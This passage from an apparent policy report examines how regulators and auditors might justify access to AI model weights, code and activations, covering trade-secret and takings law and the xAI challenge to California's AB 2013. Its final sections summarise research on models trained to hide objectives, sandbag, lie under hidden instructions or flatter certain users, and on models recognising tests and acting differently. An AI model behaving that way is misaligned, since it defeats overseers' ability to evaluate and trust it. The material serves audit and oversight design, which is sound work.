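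OSHA's original rule of 1983 gave this access only to health professionals. A federal appeals court objected, and OSHA (1985) extended the access to employees and their representatives. OSHA itself does not have to follow the procedure, because manufacturers must give it the information on request, even when they claim a trade secret. The chemical rule is therefore a better model for independent auditors than for regulators. It could be reasonable to require an auditor with no legal powers to explain its need in writing, even if a regulator asking for the same file did not have to.

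### The fight over trading algorithms

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, tried to get source code without a test of need or a subpoena. By 2014 automated systems were on at least one side of almost 80% of trading in some kinds of futures, and the CFTC worried that a faulty program could disrupt a market. When it met in November 2015 to propose Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo asked whether access to source code should require a higher standard, such as a subpoena. An official cited the ordinary rule on business records in reply, according to DSG's (2015) summary of the meeting.

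The CFTC's draft rule would have required automated trading firms to keep a repository of their source code and open it to inspection like their other records. Many firms replied that the CFTC should need a subpoena to see the code. They worried about hackers, and some added that officials could learn little from the code without log files of what a program did. Better Markets, a public interest group, supported the draft because it thought regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

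The CFTC's revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), let officials see source code only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners themselves had to approve either one. The CFTC normally used subpoenas to investigate suspected violations. It kept the special call because it might also need to read code when it did not suspect anyone of breaking the law, such as after an unusual market event.

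Giancarlo voted against the revised version. He argued that a subpoena lets the owner challenge the scope, timing and manner of a demand before handing anything over, while the special call left those decisions to the CFTC. He also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Days earlier, a bank regulator had disclosed that a former employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find the drives. Giancarlo feared that foreign governments would copy the rule, and noted that China had already tried to obtain source code from American technology companies.

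Giancarlo then cited *Morton Salt* to argue that the CFTC could get a subpoena easily and so did not need the special call. But if subpoenas were that easy to get, they would have given the firms little protection against a demand made for a weak reason. The main advantage of a subpoena was that a firm could refuse it and make its case to a judge. The two sides were arguing about the right to object, and neither proposed that the CFTC should have to prove need.

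In *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), the CFTC dropped the whole regulation by three votes to two and decided not to pursue rules that would make firms divulge source code "absent a subpoena". Commissioner Brian Quintenz, quoted by the futures industry association FIA, called the earlier plan "likely unconstitutional", although no court had ruled on it. The majority also objected to the rule's registration requirements and its fixed list of risk controls, so the dispute over source code does not fully explain the withdrawal. Still, the dispute suggests that companies will fight hard against an access rule that gives them no chance to object, even when the regulator promises to use it rarely.

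### Limits from trade agreements

Trade agreements can further restrict a regulator's choice. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada that took effect in 2020, bars each country from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in that code, from another member's companies as a condition of importing, selling or using their software. But a regulator or court may require a company to preserve the code and make it available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

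The exception requires a specific occasion, but not proof of need or even suspicion, since officials can inspect without either. A rule requiring every foreign developer to deposit its code with the government before launch would probably breach the article, while a demand for code during an inspection of one model would not. The bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal falls between the two, because officials running its testing programme could ask for code before a model's release.

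The article may not protect weights, because they are hard to describe as an algorithm expressed in source code. Governments have also become less keen on such clauses. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for a similar one in World Trade Organization talks, to leave room for domestic debate about regulating technology.

### Whether regulators should have to show need

The best reason for requiring authorities to show that they need access is that it would limit the number of copies of a model, each of which gives thieves another target. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency could ask for weights out of what the Court called "official curiosity", as long as a statute covered the request. A test of need would also make officials decide what they are trying to find out, which could save them from mistakes like asking for trading code without the logs needed to understand it.

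Supporters can also argue that a test of need would help a new access law survive in court. This argument is weaker than it looks in the United States, because the University of Pennsylvania lost its case over tenure files and agencies routinely enforce demands on relevance alone. But no court has ruled on a demand for a copy of a leading model's weights, and a judge might well treat that differently from a demand for a tenure file. In the EU, a record of why officials needed the access would help them show that a demand was proportionate.

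The main objection to requiring evidence of a problem before granting access is that supervisors are supposed to find problems before anyone has a claim. A bank examiner who could open loan files only after showing that the bank was in trouble would usually find problems too late. AI regulators would have the same difficulty with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested.

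A test of need could also take away powers that regulators already have. If lawmakers applied the court test to every request, developers could dispute requests for the standard documentation they must now simply give the European Commission.

Delay is a more serious problem for AI than it was for tax software. The IRS may have to wait 180 days for a working copy of a program, while *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) puts the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. A regulator on the IRS's timetable could get access to a model that the developer had already replaced.

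But delay matters more for some questions than for others. Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because new models and new ways around their safeguards keep appearing. Findings about security controls last longer, and those about who can stop a release last longest. A three-month dispute over board minutes would be inconvenient, but the minutes would still be useful afterwards.

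The two sides mostly worry about different things. The objections to a test of need are convincing for documents and routine testing, where disclosure does limited harm and supervisors have to look widely, but much less convincing for a copy of the weights.

### A rising scale

An obvious compromise is to require more justification for more dangerous access. A regulator would need no special justification for documents and ordinary testing. It would have to give written reasons for access to internal values or code, and pass a strict test before taking away a copy of the weights.

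The scale should follow the harm that disclosure could cause, which does not always depend on the type of material. An internal report that explains how to get dangerous biological advice out of a model may need more protection than the activations from a harmless test. Material at the bottom of the scale would still need safeguards. Tax law separates safeguards from what the authority must show to get access. The IRS has to protect any software it receives, and an IRS legal memo applies the same safeguards to a taxpayer's custom-built program when nobody has asked for the source code.

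Litigants need the evidence to justify asking for it, a circular problem that a rising scale would partly solve. Suppose a regulator suspects evaluation awareness. It would start with the developer's test results and usage logs, which require no special showing. If the model refuses dangerous requests in tests but often complies with similar ones from customers, the regulator has a concrete reason to ask for activations.

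The case is harder when the tests and the logs both look fine. The model may be safe, or it may be hiding its behaviour well enough to avoid detection. If the regulator has to produce evidence of a problem to get access, it is in the same position as a litigant who has been refused the source code.

The wording of the middle step therefore matters a great deal. Before it asks for code, the IRS has to show that it cannot tell whether a tax return is right, but it does not have to show that the return is wrong. An AI regulator could meet a similar standard by explaining which question remains open and why more outside testing would not settle it. Like the toxicologist, it would describe the limits of its own methods, which it knows, without having to guess at the developer's secrets.

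This standard has a weakness. Testing from outside can never completely rule out that a model is hiding something, so a regulator with that concern could pass the middle step almost every time. The regulator would still have to name the model, the question and the internal values it wants, but developers would have to rely mainly on safeguards, such as keeping the work on their own computers.

People who do not know what exists, like the job applicants suing Workday, can fail even a modest requirement to be specific. The lowest level of the scale should therefore include an inventory of the developer's models, evaluations and main records. A regulator could then ask for an item by name, and the developer would find it harder to deny that the item exists.

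The strict test for a copy of the weights would not bring back the circular problem if the regulator can already study the weights on the developer's premises. The regulator would then have to show why that access is not enough, for example, that the developer's computers are too slow or that the company could interfere with the results. It would know about such obstacles from having tried to work there.

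Time limits would have to be much shorter than the IRS's 180 days. Congress's remedy is still worth applying to developers that withhold the milder access, since it makes their delay a reason to compel more intrusive access. An emergency exception like the one for chemicals would also help after a serious incident, by letting the regulator give its written reasons later. The exception should cover access on the developer's premises but not copies of the weights, because the regulator could not undo a leak if its reasons for taking a copy turned out to be poor.

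## Testing the developer's claim of secrecy and harm

If greater harm requires a stronger justification, someone has to check the developer's claim of harm, and the developer has most of the facts. The court test for trade secrets therefore requires the holder to show first that the material is secret and that disclosing it would cause harm. Tobacco companies made a strong showing when they fought a Massachusetts law on cigarette ingredients. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a weak one in 2026 when it tried to block a California law on training data.

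### What a specific showing looks like

The facts in the First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) are a good template for a claim of secrecy. Massachusetts wanted a list of the added ingredients in every tobacco brand, in order of amount. Only a few people inside each company knew the whole formula for any one brand. Suppliers signed confidentiality agreements and shipped their products in packages that disguised the contents. Some of the companies had tried to copy one another's products and failed, because they could work out the chemical composition but not a recipe. The companies also explained that even a list would harm them, because a rival who already knew the chemical composition could use the list to get much closer to the formula. The state did not dispute this.

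California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data covering twelve topics, such as where the data came from and whether it includes personal information. xAI argued that this would expose its secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets, and that it never alleged its own were unique, unusually large, or cleaned in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

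An AI developer could give evidence like the tobacco companies', preferably in a sworn statement from someone who works with the material. The details would differ for each kind of model internals.

| Material | Evidence of secrecy | Evidence of harm | What would undercut the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Who can copy them, and how many copies exist | The cost of training; abilities that no freely downloadable model has | The developer has published them, or free models have caught up |
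| Source code | Which files the company wrote itself, as opposed to public libraries | The method a rival would copy, or the component an attacker would exploit | The company has described the method in a paper |
| Training data | Which datasets, mixtures or filters are unusual | How much time or money a rival would save; licences that forbid disclosure | Rivals openly use the same sources in the same way |
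| Internal evaluations | Which tests and results nobody outside has seen | The passages that would teach misuse; the questions a developer could train on | The company has already published the results |
| User logs | Who can read them, and what the company promised its users | What would still identify people after the company removed their names | The sample contains no personal or business information |

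The level of detail matters most for training data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gives the example of a developer with a new way of filtering datasets. The developer could disclose that it filters them without revealing how. It might then have no good reason to refuse to describe its data to an auditor, but a strong reason to refuse to hand over the filter. Even a summary can sometimes expose a secret, though. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, imagines a testing procedure that rivals could reconstruct from its basic premise.

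A developer's claim of secrecy and harm is easiest to make for weights, partly because they have so little other legal protection. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that weights lack the human author that copyright requires, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. Unlike a novelist, who still owns the copyright after a manuscript leaks, a developer could lose its only property right in its weights if they became public.

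### Four harms that need different evidence

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence on the ground that it could speed up other developers. Anthropic might have feared losing its lead, and it might also have feared that a less careful company would build something dangerous sooner. Money can compensate for a lost lead, at least in principle, but not for a disaster. A developer should therefore have to say which of these harms it means.

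The competitive harm from disclosure depends on who receives the information and how long it stays valuable. An AI developer that refuses to show records of a two-year-old model should have to explain why those records would still help a rival, as Bridgestone did for its retired rubber formula.

The risk of theft by criminals or foreign states depends mainly on where the material goes, because even an honest auditor may have a poorly defended computer. A developer that raises this harm should compare the auditor's security with its own. Its objection is very weak if the material never leaves the developer's machines.

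Exposing personal data harms users more than the company, and that harm has little to do with commercial value. A developer should identify the fields that contain private information and explain what would remain after removing them. Some of the exposure may already exist, because an outsider who can only send a model carefully chosen inputs can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in its training data, as Musser describes.

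Disclosure can do harm even when the material has no commercial value. Some evaluation reports could teach misuse, and lists of test questions are of little use once developers can train on the answers. If a regulator wrote the questions, the developer may be the party that should not see them. Musser adds that even general information about how a company collects data could help someone plant manipulated material online for its next model to train on.

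The four state bills that Hattingh reviewed in 2025 let developers redact their published safety plans on separate grounds: public safety, national security, cybersecurity and trade secrets. He proposed limiting only the trade secret ground, so that a developer could not withhold information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk merely because secrecy was profitable. It could still withhold instructions for building a weapon. An access rule could likewise require the developer to give one of these grounds for each passage it wants to withhold.

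### Who would see it, and how

Texas requires tobacco companies to report almost the same information that Massachusetts wanted, brand by brand and in order of quantity, but forbids officials to publish any list that qualifies as a trade secret. The companies complied and, as the First Circuit noted, never challenged the Texas law. They objected much more to the risk of publication than to officials reading the lists.

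A similar difference exists for AI. Suppose a regulator's expert reads an evaluation report at the developer's office and leaves without a copy. No rival has seen the report, and a thief has no new place to steal it from. If the expert takes a copy back to the agency, the risk of theft goes up, and if the agency posts it online, the report is no longer secret. A developer that responds to an inspection request by describing the harm of publication has not shown that the inspection would hurt it.

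An expert who inspects material on the developer's premises will remember some of it and may later work for a competitor. The expert could remember a valuable training trick, but nobody can memorise the weights of a large language model. On-site inspection therefore protects the weights, which are the most dangerous item to lose, better than it protects the company's research plans.

A developer may also reasonably ask which law would keep its submissions to a regulator confidential. The First Circuit described the Massachusetts public records law as protecting trade secrets only if a company had submitted them voluntarily, to help develop policy, and under a promise of confidentiality. Under a law like that, secrets a company was legally required to submit would have less protection than secrets it volunteered.

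### Signs of an overbroad claim

Companies have an incentive to claim too much. The definition of a trade secret is broad, Hattingh points out, and often nobody finds out whether something qualifies until a court rules on it. In the meantime, a company loses little by treating every doubtful item as secret. An official should be suspicious when:

- the company uses the same label or the same paragraph of justification for every document
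- it has already published the information, for example in a research paper or a sales brochure
- its rivals disclose the same kind of information without apparent damage
- it has given the material to contractors or business partners, especially without confidentiality terms
- the harm it describes is really embarrassment or a possible lawsuit

xAI's case had some of these signs. The day after it sued, it published a short summary of its training data that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted their own summaries without going to court, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes.

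None of these signs is conclusive, because a combination can be secret even when all its parts are public. Every ingredient in the cigarettes was publicly available, and outsiders knew some of the ingredients in particular brands, but a rival could not get the complete list for any one brand. Sharing material under a proper contract doesn't make it public either. It mostly undermines the claim that no outsider can safely see it, since the company has already trusted one. Even a very broad claim may be correct. According to Hattingh, a company's knowledge of what does not work can be a trade secret, and so can the fact that it is pursuing a particular capability.

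Hattingh's remedy is for the developer to send its redactions and its reasons to the state's attorney general, who could contest them. The developer could then defend the redactions or suggest another way to provide the information. Hattingh notes that the federal government can already challenge secrecy claims about hazardous chemicals, and that members of the public can petition it to do so. If a developer had made thousands of redactions, an official could check a random sample first and send the whole set back if many in the sample failed.

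### When compelled disclosure takes property

American developers also have a constitutional argument. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets that state law treats as property.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. It sued over rules that let the EPA publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' later applications. The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

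- Before 22 October 1972, the law promised nothing about confidentiality for these data. Monsanto could not reasonably rely on secrecy, so there was no taking.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law let companies mark their data as trade secrets and guaranteed that these would stay confidential. If the EPA now published the data, or used them for a rival in a way the old law had not allowed, it might be taking property.
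- After that, the law warned companies that the EPA could disclose the data. A company that submitted them anyway, in exchange for the economic benefits of registration, could "hardly" call this a taking.

The justices overturned a lower court's order blocking the rules, because Monsanto could seek compensation from the federal government for any taking. At the federal level, then, a successful takings claim may only make disclosure more expensive for the government.

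The Massachusetts law let the state publish an ingredient list if officials had a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication could reduce risks to public health, and if the state's attorney general advised that it would not be an unconstitutional taking. Two of the three judges who reheard the case in 2002 found the law unconstitutional, for different reasons, as Musser explains. One thought that publishing a trade secret destroys the whole property and is therefore automatically a taking. The other thought that rule should apply only to land, so he used a more flexible test from a 1978 case, *Penn Central*. Under that test, a court considers how much value the owner loses, whether the owner had invested with a reasonable expectation of secrecy, and the character of the government's action. He concluded that the law failed this test.

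The two cases differ over what counts as a fair exchange. In *Monsanto*, registration of a pesticide was enough of a benefit. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the judges did not think permission to keep selling a legal product was a substantial benefit, and they considered the health gains speculative and the loss enormous. A state that made AI developers publish secrets merely to stay on the market would be in much the same position as Massachusetts, but offering something extra, such as protection from some lawsuits, would strengthen its case.

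Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down an entire statute for taking trade secrets, and the First Circuit's ruling does not bind courts in California. Massachusetts had offered companies no way to claim compensation, and Musser thinks lawmakers can reduce the risk by providing one, such as the arbitration scheme in the pesticide law.

### xAI's challenge to California

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It claimed that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it called the law a regime "that hands competitors a roadmap".

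On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could therefore sue. xAI's takings claim failed at this stage because its evidence was vague, but the company could still return with better evidence. The judge allowed that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026).

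AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the governor signed it. LawAI thinks this could strengthen xAI's takings claim, because xAI could not have known about the disclosure duty when it built its earlier models. Hattingh replies that the law has not traditionally protected summaries of AI training data, and that xAI should have expected regulation of such a new industry.

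The speech claim came closer to success. The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak as well as to silence them. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products, so he applied an intermediate test, which requires the state to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, but that this was not enough to suspend the law. He also thought it too early to call the law vague, and noted that xAI had used "dataset", a word it claimed was unclear, throughout its complaint.

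xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued in May that "consumer curiosity" is not a sufficient reason to compel speech, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief for the other side, which argued that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about products.

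The judges heard the appeal on 18 November, and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the proceedings in his court. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a win for xAI would not settle its claims.

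The judges could accept some of AB 2013's twelve topics and reject others. The Ninth Circuit did something similar in a dispute over California's climate reporting laws. It let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

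### Confidential access by an auditor

Developers can argue that these cases protect them even from an auditor who publishes nothing. Their best support is *Monsanto*, where the EPA could have taken property merely by using the company's data to assess a rival's product. An auditor who learned a secret testing method at one developer and used it at the next might cause a similar loss. A developer could add that compensation would do little to make up for an auditor leaking the weights, since the weights are hard to value and the amount owed could exceed what an agency could pay.

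Confidential access, however, leaves most of the property intact. The owner can still use the secret, sell products based on it and keep it from competitors, so the argument that disclosure wipes out its value does not apply. Under *Penn Central*, the loss would also usually be small, provided nothing leaked. In *Monsanto*, the company was not suing to stop the EPA from reading its data to judge Monsanto's own pesticides. A rule that let auditors use a developer's secrets only to assess that developer would avoid most of the takings problem.

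The speech argument is also weaker against access for auditors and regulators than against public disclosure. Judge Bernal distinguished between laws that make a company address the public directly and laws that make it report to the government. He placed AB 2013 in the first group, which he treated as more suspect. An auditor who reads existing files does not make the developer write anything new. Hattingh concedes, as a point in xAI's favour, that disclosure to regulators could serve some of the public interest behind AB 2013.

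The reply is the stronger argument, but it is an inference. The tobacco companies never challenged the Texas law in court, and neither *Monsanto* nor *Philip Morris* concerned anything like a copy of a leading model's weights.

Musser suggests that lawmakers reduce the risk of a takings claim by not promising to keep submitted material secret forever. A regulator that makes such a promise may have to compensate the developer if it later decides that the public needs to know. But developers will resist access without some promise of confidentiality, so the promise should be narrow, with its exceptions written into the law from the start. For example, a regulator might promise never to publish weights or training methods but reserve the right to announce that a model has failed a safety test.

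## Showing that less intrusive access will not do

A developer who has shown that disclosure would do real harm will usually offer less intrusive access, such as more test queries or a summary of its own results. The requester then has to show that this would not be enough to answer its question. In the tyre cases, the judges had to choose between experts because nobody had measured how much knowing the formula would add to tests on the finished tyre. Researchers have begun to measure how much access to an AI model's internals adds to tests of its outputs, and their results do not consistently favour either side.

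### Where the claim came from

The usual argument for deeper access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024). At the time, outside auditors of leading models mostly sent prompts and read the answers. Casper and colleagues objected that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors who can only send prompts also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

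They also matched audit techniques to the access each one needs. Prompts are enough for standard test sets and attacks written by hand. An auditor needs deeper access to study the model's internal mechanisms or to fine-tune it, which means giving it a little extra training that may bring out hidden abilities. But the auditor could run every technique on their list through a system that carries out the analysis without releasing the weights. Their argument therefore supports deep access much better than it supports giving the auditor a copy of the weights.

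The paper reviews techniques but does not compare audits, and an audit may not need a technique that requires activations. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) came closer to a direct comparison. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and training data found it, while the team with only API access did not. This is good evidence that access can matter, but it comes from four teams and one model. The successful access also included both the weights and the training data, so a developer could reasonably offer the data and withhold the weights.

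### Varying access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues separately varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor had, and how large the auditor's detector was. The detector is a small neural network that learns to spot the problem in question. They trained a detector 64 times for each combination and scored it on cases not used in training. This shows when more queries can and cannot make up for less access.

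One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the detector between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. For all but the smallest detectors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Access to internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs. An auditor who suspects a gap in hiring scores should ask for more queries before asking for activations.

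Another task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. For example, a dishonest developer asked how the model scores a job applicant might return the higher score of a similar applicant. The experiment used 1,500 small classifiers, and each false answer came from an input that was hard to distinguish from the real one.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen manipulated answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, the detectors scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the raw score behind each answer raised the average by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.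 The early layers probably still carry traces of the input, while a yes-or-no answer gives no information about which input produced it.

The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were asked whether simple statements were true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. A hidden instruction told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. The detector received the question and the reply, but not the instruction. The table gives the largest detector's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

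| What the auditor has | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the replies | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The text and the probabilities of the words in it | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer, close to the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 replies did slightly better than one with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. The best results needed both the layer and 3,000 replies, but deeper layers added very little, so a request for one layer would be much easier to justify than a request for all of them. The benefit also varied between models. With a smaller detector and only the text of 3,000 replies, the score was 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on a model from Mistral, so a requester can't assume that a result for one model applies to another.

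The detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. These included denying knowledge to a user who had announced a harmful plan, and deliberately choosing a wrong answer for such a user. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The detectors for two of the models were no better than chance at recognising deliberate wrong answers. More training examples usually made the detectors that used hidden layers slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lies.

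Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie. If so, an auditor who could read the hidden instructions in the developer's logs might not need activations to catch this kind of lie. The experiment offers much less support for deep access in the harder case, where a model lies without being instructed to.

Two of the three tasks used small classifiers with only five inputs, and the third relied mostly on lies told on the researchers' instructions. The detectors also could not choose their next query based on the last answer, as a human auditor would. A better method might achieve more with the same access. These results give a regulator reason to expect that activations would help with some questions, but they do not prove that activations are necessary for a particular model.

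### Results that favour outside tests

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated every version with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without using the model's internals. They had a second model write many varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent.

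Tools that used internals helped with some models but never matched the best tools that worked without them. One tool changed the activations to make the model more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, so the agent followed false leads.

One version of the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent discover this. But when the agent had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

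In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep secrets, such as the user's gender. They got the best results by forcing the model to begin its answer with words like "My secret is". Tools that use the model's internals also helped, but less. A developer could cite this study against a request for activations, but not to show that ordinary customer access is enough. The researchers acknowledge that their "black-box" methods include unusual functions, such as making a model write the user's next message or continue raw text without the usual chat format, and customers often can't use these. A requester may therefore need special access that reveals no internals.

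The success of outside tests also depends on how much the model reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily models mentioned their planted biases and how often an outside audit succeeded. It also recommends judging tools that use model internals together with prompts, because an auditor with access to activations can almost certainly send prompts too. The useful comparison is therefore between prompts alone and prompts with activations.

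On the hardest of the 56 models, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. The failure of outside tests therefore does not by itself prove that internal tests would work. Better investigators could change the results, since the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best of late 2026. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

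The most useful access may be permission to train the model, rather than to prompt it or read its activations. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) found that outside tests missed models that were hiding their abilities and that internal detectors raised false alarms, while a small amount of extra training restored the hidden abilities.

Even a dramatic result from inside a model may not answer the auditor's question. In steering, a researcher changes a model's behavior by adding numbers to its activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under practical assumptions, almost certainly no prompt would put the model in exactly the same internal state as steering does. Dangerous behavior under steering therefore does not show that the model would be dangerous when a customer uses it.

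The proof covers internal states, though, and different states can lead to the same words, so some prompt might still produce the same harmful answer. An auditor who wants to steer a model should explain whether the concern is what customers can do, what someone who stole the weights could do, or how the model behaves when it does not detect that it is being tested.

### When a model can recognise a test

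Evaluation awareness is a more serious problem for outside testing, because a model that recognises the test may give well-behaved answers to any additional queries too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators should assume it is always present and always affects black-box results. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but it has some good evidence.

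In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This shows that what a model believes about being tested can change its behaviour. The experiment directly supports access to editable reasoning, which ordinary customers lack, but it did not require access to activations.

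The case for access to activations is that a model can be aware it is being tested without saying so. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic found stated awareness of testing at a rate of 0.8% in its Mythos Preview model, while its internal tools found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%. An auditor who could read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of this awareness.

Outside evaluation has also failed in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names the evaluator as Apollo and the developer as Anthropic. The exhaustion requirement calls for a failed attempt like this one.

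But internal signals are also hard to interpret. Heidari and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness in six open models. At the best layer of each model, a simple detector separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet for every model, at least 93.9% of replies showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies would show it.

The models may have noticed the tests without mentioning them, or the detector may have picked up some other difference, since test questions often look quite unlike casual chats. Moving the activations in the direction the detector had found made several models mention testing more, so the signal has some meaning. But a regulator could not treat it as proof that a model would behave worse outside the test.

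A developer might offer to make the tests more realistic instead, which is a sensible alternative to try because it requires no access to internals. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) mentions efforts of this kind by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. According to the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), this approach is limited because nobody yet gives some dangerous tasks to a model. A model could therefore suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the details.

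The same case study suggests how to check whether realistic tests are good enough. The institute counts how often a model mentions being tested, and asks it to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. If the model can still tell them apart after the developer has improved the tests, the requester has evidence that realistic tests are inadequate. If it can't, the case for access to activations is weaker, although a deceptive model might pretend not to know. The requester would first need some logs of real use to make the comparison.

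Apollo Research also proposes a rule of parity. If a developer's own evaluators relied on some kind of access, outside evaluators should get equivalent access unless the developer shows that it is unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well. This would put the burden of proof on the company that has used both methods and knows the difference. But a developer could avoid the rule by not using internal tools in its own evaluations, and the rule would not help with a method that nobody at the company had tried.

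### A working rule

Before asking for anything sensitive, a requester could write down three things:

1. the question that the audit has to answer
2. the cheapest access that could answer it, counting both the cost and the risk of disclosure
3. the result that would show that this access had failed

The question must be narrow enough that some result could settle it. Auditors can't answer "Is this model safe?" however much access they have, but they can investigate whether the model refuses fewer dangerous requests when it classifies the user as real. The table applies the rule to five questions.

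| Question | Cheapest access worth trying | What failure would look like | Next request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do hiring scores differ between two groups? | Well-chosen queries | After the agreed number of queries, the margin of error is still larger than the gap that matters | More queries |
| Did the developer report the model's real answers? | The raw scores behind the answers | The auditor cannot catch false answers planted as a check | Hidden layers, including the one nearest the input |
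| Does the model lie to users? | Replies, word probabilities and the model's hidden instructions | The detector misses too many lies in a set where the auditor knows the truth | One hidden layer for a sample of replies |
| Does the model behave better in tests? | Usage logs and realistic tests | The model can still tell the tests from real use | Editable reasoning, then activations |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Special prompting functions, such as forced openings | These functions miss objectives planted in similar models | Training data or activations |

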